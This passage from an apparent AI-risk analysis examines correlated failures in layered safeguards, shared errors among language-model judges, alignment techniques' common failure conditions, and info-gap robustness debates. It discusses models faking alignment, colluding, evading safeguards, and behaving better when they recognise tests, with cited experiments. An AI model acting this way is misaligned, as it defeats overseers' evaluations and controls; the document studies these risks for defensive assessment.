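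The rarer the failures, the harder it is to check for dependence. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to make it an axiom. A developer who multiplies several small failure probabilities to reach one in a million faces the same difficulty.

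### Shared errors among language models

Many AI safeguards are language models, so it matters whether language models make mistakes on the same occasions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of benchmarks, covering 71 models, if two models picked their wrong answers at random, they would pick the same one a third of the time. When both were wrong, the real models agreed substantially more often, and one closely related pair did so 97% of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models.

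A benchmark of Colombian law shows how shared errors affect voting. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

For barriers, unlike votes, it matters only whether they fail on the same occasion, not whether they choose the same wrong answer. In the Colombian study, all 15 models were wrong on 1.6% of questions. If their errors were independent, with the best model wrong 9.5% of the time and each of the other 14 wrong half the time, all 15 would be wrong on about 6 questions in a million. Some of the 1.6% could be due to mistakes in the answer key, which would count against every model at once.

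*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) directly measures the correlation between models' errors when they judge which of two replies is better. The average correlation was 0.42 among leading models from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 among models in Google's Gemini family. The leading models were more accurate than a group of open-weight models but shared more of their errors, and the experiment does not identify why.

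If three barriers each failed with probability 0.05, had a correlation of 0.42 between each pair, and followed the formula with d, the probability of all three failing together would be about 0.021, or about 170 times the independent value. Judging replies is a different task from blocking misuse, so the correlation of 0.42 only indicates how much dependence an analyst should be prepared to consider. The tolerable value of d, 0.018, is much smaller than 0.42.

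Models' errors are even more strongly correlated in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three leading models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. Part of this correlation may arise because an outcome that surprises everyone gives every forecaster a similar error.

In Yang's tests of actual safeguards that check AI agents' actions, two AI judges missed the same cases nearly five times as often as would be expected if their failures were independent. An AI judge and a layer of fixed rules missed the same cases at close to the rate expected under independence.

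### Do alignment techniques share failure conditions?

The same question arises for the methods developers use to make models safe in the first place. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to defence in depth, which means using several protections so that a model stays safe if some of them fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, argue that the value of this approach depends on whether the protections fail under the same conditions. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1, the probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 0.1 if they always fail together.

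Dung and Mai examine seven alignment techniques, which aim to make an AI system behave as people intend:

- Human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and training rewards the answers they prefer.
- AI feedback: another AI system gives the ratings, following written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model.
- Debate: AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge.
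- Representation engineering: researchers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty.
- Scientist AI: developers build a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals.
- Iterated amplification: a person divides hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, and the results train a stronger one.

They then ask which of seven conditions could make each technique fail. The table below rearranges their results.

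| Condition | Techniques that could fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Safety costs more than developers will pay | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
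| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

Dung and Mai assess two techniques less favourably in their text than in their table. They write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but mark it in the table as prone to neither. They also write that extreme capabilities are a failure condition for Scientist AI, but mark this as unclear in the table.

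Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training take few extra resources to add to current methods, but all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions. Using them together may therefore give much less protection than three independent methods would. Debate and representation engineering share only the last condition in the table. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining these two, and more generally on techniques that fail under different conditions from the leading ones, even if they fail more often. For example, if one barrier fails with probability 0.05, adding a second that always fails when the first does leaves the joint failure probability at 0.05, while adding an independent one that fails with probability 0.2 cuts it to 0.01.

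The table does not give a value for γ. A technique counts as vulnerable if its chance of failing under a condition is more than negligible. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and do not estimate how likely the conditions are. To use it in a calculation, an analyst would have to estimate the probability that at least one shared condition occurs and how likely the techniques are to fail when it does. For example, if each of the five conditions had a 1% chance of occurring, γ could be as high as 5%.

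A filter may fail on one request and work on the next, but whether a model learned to pretend during training doesn't change between requests. In the simplest case, testing a model on a million requests therefore provides only one independent chance to find out whether it did, and a model that pretends well may pass every test.

### Adversaries and diverse designs

The online magazine Foom reported on Dung and Mai's work. When the report appeared on the forum LessWrong, a reader argued that measuring correlation doesn't matter against an intelligent adversary, who can make normally uncorrelated failures happen at the same time. The person who posted the report accepted this as "a valid criticism".

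The objection is right about ordinary tests, which measure how often barriers fail together only on the requests the testers chose. Suppose the three barriers fail independently in such tests, and 1 request in 8,000 gets past all of them. Suppose also that each barrier always treats the same request the same way. Someone who finds one of those requests and repeats it will succeed every time. If 1% of harmful attempts reuse such a request, the joint failure probability is at least 0.01, the value of γ in the earlier table, even though the barriers were independent in the tests. An AI system that deliberately evaded its safeguards would create the same problem.

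An adversary can get past all three barriers only if some request defeats them all. Shared weaknesses therefore matter even more when an adversary is searching for them. The average frequency of joint failure is no longer a useful measure, because one rare weakness may be enough.

The usual reply is to make the barriers different from one another. Eslamimehr uses the common-cause bound to argue for different vendors, training data and types of input, and for making sure that the layers do not all depend on the same policy. These differences could reduce the number of requests that defeat every barrier and make the remaining ones harder to find.

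The benefit of combining different safeguards depends on how they differ. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, using judges from different providers did little to reduce shared errors, although leading and open-weight models shared fewer errors with each other than models within either group did. Adding a different type of model may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that the errors of language models are correlated with those of specialised decision models that grade work against a set of criteria. Possible reasons include shared training data and overly literal reading by both kinds of judge. Pairing an AI judge with fixed rules seems more promising, but the tests supporting this involved no adversary who adapted to the safeguards.

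A developer who relies on diversity therefore needs evidence from people trying to defeat all the barriers at once. If they succeed, the barriers share a weakness. If they fail, the result limits γ only for adversaries with similar skill, time and access, so the developer still has to judge how much more a determined adversary could do.

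## When the estimates share the same mistake

Barriers can fail independently of one another and still give much less protection than a developer expects, because one mistake has made all the estimates too low. Suppose a developer tests three barriers separately but uses the same grader for all of them. The grader reports that each barrier misses 5% of harmful requests. In fact it overlooks half of the misses, so each barrier misses 10%. If the barriers fail independently, all three miss 1 request in 1,000, whereas the estimates imply 1 in 8,000. No barrier's failure makes another's more likely, but the estimates are wrong together. (Calculations without a named source are illustrations here too.)

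Conversely, each barrier's estimate can be exactly right while a common cause sometimes disables all three. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tells analysts to handle the two problems separately. Its 2009 *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (probabilistic risk assessments) says that allowing for one does not necessarily allow for the other. For example, a single event might disable all the pumps in one system of a nuclear plant, but a shared error may affect the estimates for more pumps than that, because analysts often use the same data for every pump of that type in the plant.

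### What a box set covers

A box set lets every estimate reach its error bound at the same time, so it includes the case in which one mistake makes all of them too low. If each of the three barrier estimates may be too low by a factor of 2, the worst-case failure probability is 0.001 whether the errors have one cause or three. Correlation between the errors makes this case more likely but doesn't change that probability. An info-gap analysis with a box set therefore gives the same robustness with or without correlation.

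This protection depends on each bound being wide enough. It is easiest to see when the overall risk rises with every input, because the worst case is then that every estimate is too low. If the risk falls as some input rises, a shared mistake may rule out the worst combination of errors that the bounds allow. In the earlier example of 2 successes in 100 attempted attacks, letting each count be wrong by a factor of 2 gave a worst-case success rate of 8%. If a single logging fault had hidden half of the successful attacks and half of the unsuccessful ones, the true rate would still be 2%.

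Finding out how much more likely the worst case becomes requires a probability distribution for the errors, which info-gap analysis does without. Let p be a barrier's true failure probability and e its estimate. Suppose ln(p/e) follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of ln 2, so that the estimate is right to within a factor of 2 about 68% of the time. The log-error of the product is the sum of the three log-errors. If r is the correlation between each pair, the standard deviation of that sum is:

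ln 2 × √(3 + 6r)

| Correlation between errors | One standard deviation in the product | Chance that the true product is over 8 times the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | factor of 3.3 | 4% |
| 0.25 | factor of 4.4 | 8% |
| 0.5 | factor of 5.5 | 11% |
| 1 | factor of 8 | 16% |

The three-barrier estimate is below the tolerated level of 0.001 by a factor of 8, so the last column also gives the chance that the system's true failure probability exceeds that level. That chance is about four times as high when the errors are fully correlated as when they are independent.

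### Smaller sets

With dozens of estimates, a box can seem far too cautious, because it seems unlikely that all of them are too low. Some analysts therefore use a smaller set that excludes this case.

The operations researchers Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed limiting the number of errors. The analyst chooses a number Γ (capital gamma, unrelated to the previous section's γ) and guards against every case in which up to Γ estimates reach their bounds while the rest are exact. If Γ equals the number of estimates, the method reduces to the box. The method was designed for sums, but it also works for barriers because the logarithm of a product is a sum.

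For the three barriers, the conclusion holds for errors up to a factor of 8 when Γ is 1, 2.8 when Γ is 2, and 2 when Γ is 3. An analyst who set Γ to 2 would report a tolerance of 2.8. But a grader that missed 60% of failures would make all three estimates too low by a factor of 2.5. Although each error is within the reported tolerance, the joint failure probability would be about 0.002, twice the tolerated level.

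Bertsimas and Sim also prove that a decision will probably still meet its requirement even if more than Γ estimates are wrong. The proof assumes that the errors are independent and that each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. Suppose a total is the sum of 100 estimates, each equally likely to be one unit too high or one unit too low. If the errors are independent, the true total is more than 20 units above the estimated total only about 2% of the time, so a Γ of 20 is enough about 98% of the time. But if a shared mistake puts all 100 errors in the same direction, the true total is 100 units above the estimated total half the time.

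An ellipsoidal set limits the combined size of the errors instead of their number. Write x1, x2 and x3 for the log-errors and s for their typical size. The set then contains every combination for which:

(x1/s)² + (x2/s)² + (x3/s)² ≤ h²

With two estimates, this set is a disc and the box is the square around it, so the disc leaves out the corners, where both errors are at their largest. If s is ln 2 and h is 1, one of three estimates can be too low by a factor of 2 only if the other two are exact. If all three are too low by the same factor, that factor can't exceed about 1.5. The product of the three probabilities can be at most about 3.3 times its estimate, compared with 8 times for the box.

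The first figure in the table is also 3.3, because one combines independent errors by adding their squares. An analyst who knows the correlation can stretch the ellipsoid in the direction the errors move together. The worst product then rises to 5.5 times the estimate at a correlation of 0.5 and to 8 times at a correlation of 1. But developers rarely have enough past estimates to measure the correlation, so the analyst has to guess it or test a range of values.

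It is often simpler to give the shared mistake its own place in the model:

p = e × g × k

Here g is a factor that applies to every estimate, and k is a separate factor for each one. The product of the estimates for three barriers is then too low by g³ times the three separate factors. If g is 1.5, g³ is about 3.4, and dividing the margin of 8 by this leaves 2.4 for the separate errors, or about 1.3 each. For harm that can arrive by ten separate routes, the same g makes the total only about 1.5 times as high.

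### When every bound is too narrow

A box protects only against errors within its bounds, and a shared mistake can make every estimate wrong by more than its bound allows. Suppose each of the three upper bounds has a 5% chance of being too low. The chance that all three are too low is about 0.01% if the errors are independent, but 5% if they are fully correlated.

Under the normal model above, the chance that the true product exceeds the box's worst case is about 0.2% with independent errors and 5% with fully correlated ones. The chance rises even though correlation lowers the probability that at least one bound is too low, from 14% to 5%. When only one bound is too low, the other two barriers usually fail less often than their bounds allow, which can keep the product below the worst case. When all three bounds are too low together, no barrier offsets the others.

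Running more trials with the same grader makes the bounds narrower without correcting the mistake.

### Why the average is too low

Correlated errors also bias averages. Suppose three barriers have the same unknown miss rate, which is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. The joint failure probability is 0.000001 if the rate is 1% and 0.000729 if it is 9%, so its mean is 0.000365. Cubing the mean miss rate of 5% gives 0.000125, about a third of that.

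If two parts share an uncertain failure rate λ, the size of the bias is exactly the variance of λ:

mean of λ² = (mean of λ)² + variance of λ

Nuclear engineers call this link the state-of-knowledge correlation, because it comes from what analysts know about the parts, not from a physical connection between them. The NRC credits Apostolakis and Kaplan, who described it in 1981, and uses their data for an example with two valves. The system fails only if neither valve opens. Each valve has a mean failure probability of 0.0015. If both valves share the same unknown failure probability, the system's mean failure probability is the mean of that probability squared, which is 0.000006. An analyst who treats the valves' failure probabilities as two separate unknowns multiplies their means and gets 0.00000225, which is too low by a factor of about 2.7. The analyst is also far too confident in the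 result, because its variance is too low by a factor of about 51.

Eckhardt and Lee's formula for independently written programs has the same form but a different meaning. Their programs actually fail together more often than independence predicts, and a long enough test will show it. In the example of the 1% and 9% miss rates, the rate is the same for every request, but nobody knows which of the two it is. A long and accurate test would find a joint failure rate of either 0.000001 or 0.000729, not their average of 0.000365.

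The bias can decide whether a system passes. Under the normal model, the three barriers have a median joint failure probability of 0.000125, whatever the correlation. The mean is about 0.00026 if the errors are independent and about 0.0011 if they are fully correlated, which is above the tolerated level. The NRC recommends comparing the mean with its acceptance guidelines, so neglecting the correlation could lead it to accept a plant it should reject.

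Sums do not have this problem, because the mean of λ + λ is twice the mean of λ. With ten rare routes to harm, a shared mistake makes the total more uncertain but barely changes its mean.

To account for the correlation, nuclear analysts group parts whose failure rates come from the same data. A computer draws one possible failure rate for each group, calculates the risk, and repeats this many times. Parts of the same type belong in different groups if their rates come from different data.

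Neglecting the correlation can also remove risks from the calculation. Analysts often discard combinations of failures that seem too rare to matter, such as those expected less than once in a billion years. The NRC warns that some of these combinations would exceed the cutoff if the analyst included the correlation. A developer who drops unlikely paths to harm before adding up the rest could make the same mistake.

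For a whole nuclear plant, the effect is often small. Choi (2017), in *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification*, cites an EPRI report that found very little difference between totals calculated with and without the correlation. Choi explains that many different kinds of failure contribute to the total, and that data from the individual plant reduce the number of parts that rely on shared data. A developer with three barriers and one test set has neither advantage. The NRC expects failure rates for new reactor designs, which have no operating history, to be more uncertain than those for existing reactors.

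### What AI estimates have in common

A single test set can make the estimate for every barrier too low, for instance if it contains too few disguised requests. It can also hide dependence between the barriers' failures.

The choice of grader can matter just as much. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 openly available models harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, in the original wording and four variations. They then checked whether each variation changed how often each model complied. Of the 140 comparisons, one showed a statistically significant change when responses were graded by keyword, and 21 did when a language model graded them.

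For the original wording, the two graders gave almost the same average compliance rate, 17.9% and 18.0%. When the models were told that the situation was real, the keyword grader gave 17.3% and the language-model grader gave 12.2%. A developer who compared the graders only on the original requests would have missed this gap. If the language-model grader was right, the keyword grader made the models look less safe than they were, so a shared mistake can make estimates too high as well as too low.

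Estimates can also share a threat model, a description of who might attack and how. If a developer's staff assume that attackers work alone and give up after a day, all their estimates may be too low for attacks by a well-funded team. A second opinion from an AI system may not reveal the mistake. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared predictions by people and language models on forecasting and social science questions, and found that the two groups' errors were positively correlated. Telling the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

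Byun and Wilder also show mathematically why this matters to someone who doesn't know how accurate the AI is. They represent that ignorance with an uncertainty set and look for a rule for combining the AI's forecast with the person's that does at least as well as the person alone throughout the set, and better in at least one case. In their main model, such a rule exists if the AI's forecasts are at least somewhat informative and its errors do not tend to go the same way as the person's. If the errors are positively correlated, the AI has to be more informative, or the person less accurate, for such a rule to exist. Someone who knew exactly how the AI's forecasts related to the truth could benefit from any new information in them.

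### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves better when it recognises a test can make every estimate based on its behaviour too low. Suppose it recognises a fraction f of the test cases, never fails in those, and otherwise behaves as it would in real use. Then:

true failure rate = measured failure rate / (1 − f)

If the model recognises half of the test cases as tests (f = 0.5), the true failure rate is twice the measured one, and if it recognises 90%, the true rate is ten times as high. At f = 0.5, three barriers that all depend on such a model's behaviour could use up their whole margin of 8. The estimate for a fixed-rule filter would not have this error, because the filter treats a request the same way in a test as in real use.

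There is good evidence that many models have some ability to recognise tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones by reading the internal activity of each of six models. It scored above 0.7 in every model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Nayan and colleagues had 37 open models sort conversations into tests and real use, and 24 did better than chance. The best scored 0.71, compared with 0.82 for people in an earlier study. Much of this apparent awareness may come from recognizing the format. When the prompts' format no longer revealed their purpose, the best score fell to 0.62, and several models that had done well dropped to about chance.

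It is less clear how recognition changes behaviour. When a prompt told the models that a grader would assess their reply, average compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0% to 13.2%. An obvious test can therefore make models look safer than a less obvious one would. But compliance fell slightly further, to 12.2%, when the prompt described the situation as real, so this comparison doesn't support Nayan and colleagues' conclusion that tests make models look safer than they are in real use. Telling a model that a situation is real is also a poor substitute for observing the model in real use.

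Describing a request as hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one model, Qwen2-7B. In a separate experiment with 2,587 matched pairs of prompts, another model refused outright 16.5% of the time when the task was described as real and 10.7% when it was described as hypothetical. Its compliance rate hardly changed, because ambiguous answers replaced most of the missing refusals. So the size of the error depends on whether the developer counts an ambiguous answer as a failure.

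Evidence about more advanced models is also mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports, citing an Anthropic document, that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. It also reports Knecht and colleagues' finding that when reasoning models say they are being tested, this has little effect on their behaviour. That is somewhat reassuring, but a model could recognise a test without saying so.

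A developer can't work out the error in a failure-rate estimate just from how well the model detects tests. Nayan and colleagues compared their measures of how well models detect tests, how much their behaviour shifts and how easily researchers can control the effect. Only one of 15 correlations between these measures was statistically significant. The estimate for a model that is good at detecting tests may therefore be more accurate than the estimate for a model that is worse at it.

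### Looking for a shared mistake

The first step is to list the test set, grader, threat model and AI model version that each estimate relies on. Anything listed more than once could be a source of shared error. Nuclear analysts do something similar when they group parts by the data behind their failure rates. The NRC notes that including the correlation is often easier than showing that it is unimportant.

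The developer can then replace one source and see whether the estimates move together. If people regrade a sample of the replies and the miss rates of three barriers go from 5% each to 9%, 10% and 11%, the original grader is the likely cause. If the rates go to 3%, 5% and 10%, separate errors are more likely. The developer can also plant known failures among the replies. If the grader finds only 50 of 100, and the planted failures are typical, every estimate that relied on it should roughly double.

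Past forecasts can also reveal a shared mistake. OpenAI's five largest misses for GPT-5.4 were all underestimates. This is weak evidence of a shared cause, because five independent misses, each equally likely to be too high or too low, would still have a 1 in 16 chance of all going the same way. The team's own investigation of the simulation is stronger evidence.

To check whether a model recognises tests, researchers can give it matched versions of a task that differ only in how much they resemble a test. They also need to know how much the model's behaviour varies by chance. Nayan and colleagues repeated identical harmless prompts and found an average difference of only 0.14 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the changes of about 5 points in their main experiment.

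Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can try to suppress its recognition that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting its internal activity, they got it to behave during a test as it did with real users. They knew what difference to look for because they had trained it into the model, but a developer testing an ordinary model would not know how it behaves when it believes nobody is testing it.

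If these checks don't show how large the shared error is, the analyst can report the largest shared factor g for which the conclusion still holds. For the three barriers, g can be at most 2, and only if there are no other errors. If g is 1.5, the separate error allowed in each estimate is smaller than the median error in OpenAI's forecasts.

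## When the truth lies far from the estimate

For the three barriers in the earlier examples, the safety conclusion holds as long as no estimate is too low by more than a factor of 2. If the estimates were guesses and the true failure probabilities are five times as high, the joint failure probability is about 0.016, some 16 times the tolerated level. An analyst can calculate the factor of 2 correctly and still approve a dangerous system. (Calculations without a named source are again illustrations.)

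This possibility is central to a long dispute about info-gap analysis. Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has campaigned against the theory since 2006. In *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*, he argues that the method fails under the severe uncertainty for which Ben-Haim recommends it.

### Searching outward from the estimate

His argument has four premises:

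1. Under severe uncertainty, the estimate may be no better than a wild guess and is likely to be badly wrong.
2. An info-gap model contains no probabilities, so it gives no reason to expect the true value near the estimate.
3. The analyst tests larger and larger sets around the estimate and stops at the first failure.
4. The robustness therefore depends only on values up to that failure, and not on how the option performs further away.

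He concludes that robustness cannot show how well an option copes with severe uncertainty.

Sniedovich compares the method to a treasure hunt in Australia where the treasure is rumoured to be in Melbourne. The searcher examines the area around Melbourne, although the treasure may be in the Simpson Desert. He also objects that robustness stays the same when the range of possible values grows. An option that first fails just over 1,000 units from the estimate has a robustness of 1,000, whether the true value could be 2,000 or 2 million units away.

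Ben-Haim agrees that the estimate may be very poor and that his sets carry no probabilities. The two men disagree about how useful a robustness figure is under those conditions.

### Maximin and the stability radius

Sniedovich also denies that the method is new. In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald set out maximin, a rule that chooses the option whose worst outcome is best. Sniedovich proves that info-gap robustness is a special case of maximin. His proof can be read as a game in which the analyst chooses a horizon h and an opponent then picks any values from the set U(h). The analyst scores h if the system still meets its requirement and zero if it doesn't.

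In the two-unit system that fails if either unit fails, with a tolerated level of 0.03, an analyst who chooses h = 0.005 is sure to score 0.005. If the analyst chooses 0.006, the opponent can pick values that give a failure probability of 0.032, which exceeds the tolerated level, so the score is zero. The robustness is 0.005, the best score the analyst can guarantee.

Ben-Haim (2010) replies that maximising robustness and maximin cannot be the same strategy because they sometimes choose different options, as in the earlier choice between the old and new monitors. But he grants that one can always describe a robustness-maximiser's choice as maximin by supposing a suitable horizon, and that maximin algorithms can often calculate robustness. The two disagree largely about what counts as the worst outcome, which Ben-Haim takes to be the lowest reward and Sniedovich takes to be a failure to meet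 the requirement. The proof is sound on Sniedovich's definition, but it concerns the method's originality and does not make any robustness figure wrong.

The connection with the stability radius matters more in practice. *Review 2-2022* (Sniedovich, 2022) collects definitions of this older measure, including one from 1962 that takes the radius of the largest circle within which a numerical formula remains stable. Sniedovich does not object when engineers use it for small disturbances around a known normal operating value. He would also accept info-gap analysis when the estimate is good and the uncertainty is mild. Forecasts of common misbehaviour in a new chat model may come close to meeting these conditions, but a guess about a catastrophe does not.

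### Ben-Haim's replies

Ben-Haim denies that the analysis is local, because the sets usually grow without limit and the analyst does not assume that the estimate is right. In his 2012 essay on risk analysis, he also argues that nobody can fix the horizon in advance, because people act on what they know and cannot know today what they will discover tomorrow. Past behaviour therefore cannot set a firm limit on future surprises, such as an attacker finding a new technique after a model's release.

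This explains why an analyst might not know the largest possible error. The objection still stands, because robustness depends only on the sets up to the first failure, no matter how many larger sets the model contains.

Ben-Haim's appeal to judgement is stronger. He says that a large robustness justifies confidence over a wide range of errors, and a small one only near the estimate. The analyst must judge which applies, and Ben-Haim calls "how robust is robust enough?" a value judgement. If the robustness covers every error that anyone considers possible, Sniedovich's objection loses its force, because no possible error outside that range could overturn the conclusion. If it covers only some of them, the analyst knows that the conclusion holds for errors up to a certain size but knows nothing about larger ones.

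Ben-Haim also cites evidence that strategies of this kind are widespread among foraging animals and in financial markets, where competition would eliminate bad strategies. But animals and traders make many decisions and learn from the results, whereas a developer may get no second chance after a catastrophic failure.

### Two filters

This invented example has the same structure as one in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, where the more robust option fails over most of the possible range. A developer must choose between two filters against misuse. Both block every ordinary attack but miss some attacks that use disguised wording. The steady filter misses 10% of disguised attacks. The adaptive filter normally misses 12.5%, but it switches to a strict mode that misses only 2% once disguised attacks make up at least 25% of all attacks. The developer does not use strict mode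 all the time because it also blocks many harmless requests.

At most 2% of all attacks may succeed. The developer estimates that 10% of attacks are disguised, but the true share could be anything from 0% to 100%.

| True share of disguised attacks | Attacks that get past the steady filter | Attacks that get past the adaptive filter |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.25% |
| 18% | 1.8% | 2.25% |
| 30% | 3% | 0.6% |
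| 60% | 6% | 1.2% |
| 100% | 10% | 2% |

The steady filter first fails the requirement when the share rises above 20%, so its robustness is 10 percentage points. The adaptive filter first fails above 16%, so its robustness is 6 points. An analyst who prefers the more robust option picks the steady filter. But the steady filter meets the requirement over only 20% of the possible range, while the adaptive filter meets it over 91%.

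Ben-Haim could fairly reply that neither margin is large if the estimate is a guess, so there is little reason to trust either filter. That reply would keep the developer from trusting the steady filter, but it would not show that the adaptive filter works in almost every possible case. A developer who considered only robustness might reject both.

Sniedovich suggests examining the whole range instead, by drawing a grid over the possibilities and counting the points at which each option meets the requirement, weighting the points differently if necessary. This method favours the adaptive filter here, but the result depends on the range. If disguised attacks could never exceed 25% of the total, the steady filter would meet the requirement across 80% of the range and the adaptive filter across 64%.

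Counting points equally also means assuming that every part of the range is equally likely. Ben-Haim warns that a uniform distribution does not represent complete ignorance, because it still specifies how likely each value is.

Only the steady filter passes if the share is between 16% and 20%, and only the adaptive filter passes if it is 25% or more. The developer can therefore work out which filter is more likely to meet the requirement by judging which of these two ranges is more likely, without a full probability distribution. Someone who regards the 10% estimate as a wild guess would probably think a share of 25% or more is more likely, but someone with good data close to 10% might not.

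This reversal can happen only because the adaptive filter improves as disguised attacks become more common. In most of the calculations for barriers and routes to harm, raising a failure probability never lowers the overall risk. If only one such probability is uncertain, and some value of it makes the overall risk too high, every higher value does too. The analyst can therefore stop at the first such value without missing a safe region above it.

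A system with several estimates can withstand more kinds of error than a system with one, even if both have the same robustness. The three barriers tolerate a common factor of 2, and so does a single barrier with an estimated failure probability of 0.0005 and a tolerated level of 0.001. If one estimate is too low by a factor of 5, the single barrier fails the test, but the three barriers pass if the other two estimates are right, because the joint failure probability is then 0.000625.

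### What users of the method say

The most detailed applied debate comes from ecology, where analysts use info-gap methods to choose nature reserves. Sniedovich quotes a 2006 paper in *Ecological Modelling* in which Moilanen and eight colleagues recommend info-gap analysis as standard practice in the computer planning of reserves. They argue that planners should prefer methods that consider errors in models and data, since nearly all the data in this field are uncertain. This is a good reason to test for some kind of error, but it doesn't settle whether tests around one estimate are enough.

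In *Fooled by local robustness*, Sniedovich warns applied ecologists that robustness can fool people as easily as randomness can. Others in the field have defended their work. According to *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making*, a page on Sniedovich's own site, Burgman set out in 2008 to show that Sniedovich had misrepresented the decision problems in ecology and conservation. Burgman is not wholly detached either, since Ben-Haim thanks him for comments on the 2012 essay.

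### Is it rational to aim for good enough?

Ben-Haim's decision rule is a form of robust satisficing, which means looking for an option that gives an acceptable result under the widest possible range of conditions, instead of the best result under the expected ones. In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) examine this rule as it is used in Robust Decision Making, a related method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the research organisation RAND. Analysts who use that method typically run a model through many possible futures to find the conditions under which a plan fails, so they rely less on a single estimate.

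The two methods are similar enough to apply to the same decision. In *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, Hall, Lempert and colleagues use each to evaluate greenhouse gas emissions paths when the climate may change abruptly beyond some threshold.

Mogensen and Thorstad discuss arguments for robust satisficing from decision theory and voting theory, then raise two challenges. One is that the rule may seem sensible only because people tacitly rely on probabilities, which deep uncertainty is supposed to rule out. With the two filters, for example, passing across 91% of a range sounds better than passing across 20%, but it is hard to say why unless the larger part is also more likely to contain the truth.

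The other challenge is to explain why anyone should settle for an acceptable result instead of looking for the best one while accounting for robustness. If the tolerated failure probability is 2%, systems that fail 1.9% and 0.1% of the time both pass, although the second harms far fewer people, and a developer who only checks whether a system passes ignores that difference. These challenges concern Robust Decision Making, but they apply to info-gap analysis too, since Ben-Haim also avoids probabilities and ranks options by the range of conditions under which they meet a requirement.

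### The chance that the whole argument is wrong

Another approach is to put a probability on the argument itself. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, presents it with an example from aviation. Suppose 90% of new, properly certified airliner models have an accident rate of at most one in ten million flights, as their makers claim. The other 10% prove much worse, at one in a hundred. Someone who boards a newly certified model without knowing which kind it is faces a risk of up to:

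0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

This is 10,000 times the claimed rate, and almost all of it comes from the 10%. Lowering the claimed rate to one in a billion would make no noticeable difference. The passenger would benefit far more if regulators could reduce the 10%. Strigini stresses that the problem arises even when analysts are honest, since even the best cannot be completely certain of their claims.

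Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg use the same reasoning in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). A risk calculation depends on its theory, model and arithmetic all being correct. If the chance of a flaw in any of them is much larger than the calculated risk, the calculation is a poor guide to the true risk. They apply this reasoning to the argument that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would not cause a catastrophe.

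The result depends heavily on the accident rate per flight if the argument is wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) point out that nobody knows this rate and that it might even be 1, in which case 90% confidence in the argument would leave a risk of about 10% per flight. Strigini therefore recommends backup claims, such as "even if the rate is not one in ten million, it is at most one in 10,000". Safe operation can also count as evidence, because a type of aircraft with a very high accident rate would probably have had accidents early.

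The table shows both effects for 90% confidence in a failure rate of one in ten million. For the case where the argument is wrong, each entry uses the failure rate that gives the highest remaining risk. The calculation assumes that flights are independent and the rate never changes.

| Safe flights so far | Highest risk without a backup claim | Highest risk with a certain backup of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
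| 0 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 110,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 250,000 |

A backup claim helps most at the start. After about 10,000 flights, safe operation alone gives the same limit.

A developer cannot confidently count each safe conversation with an AI model as separate evidence, because millions of them may amount to only one independent test of whether the model is pretending to be aligned. A new version of the model may also need its own record of safe use.

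For the three barriers, the developer can calculate how high the chance of a wrong argument can be before the overall risk exceeds the tolerated level of 0.001. Their estimated joint failure probability is 0.000125. Suppose that if the argument is wrong, the barriers always fail together, with probability 0.05. The chance of a wrong argument can then be at most about 1.8%. If harm would be certain whenever the argument is wrong, that chance must be below 0.09%.

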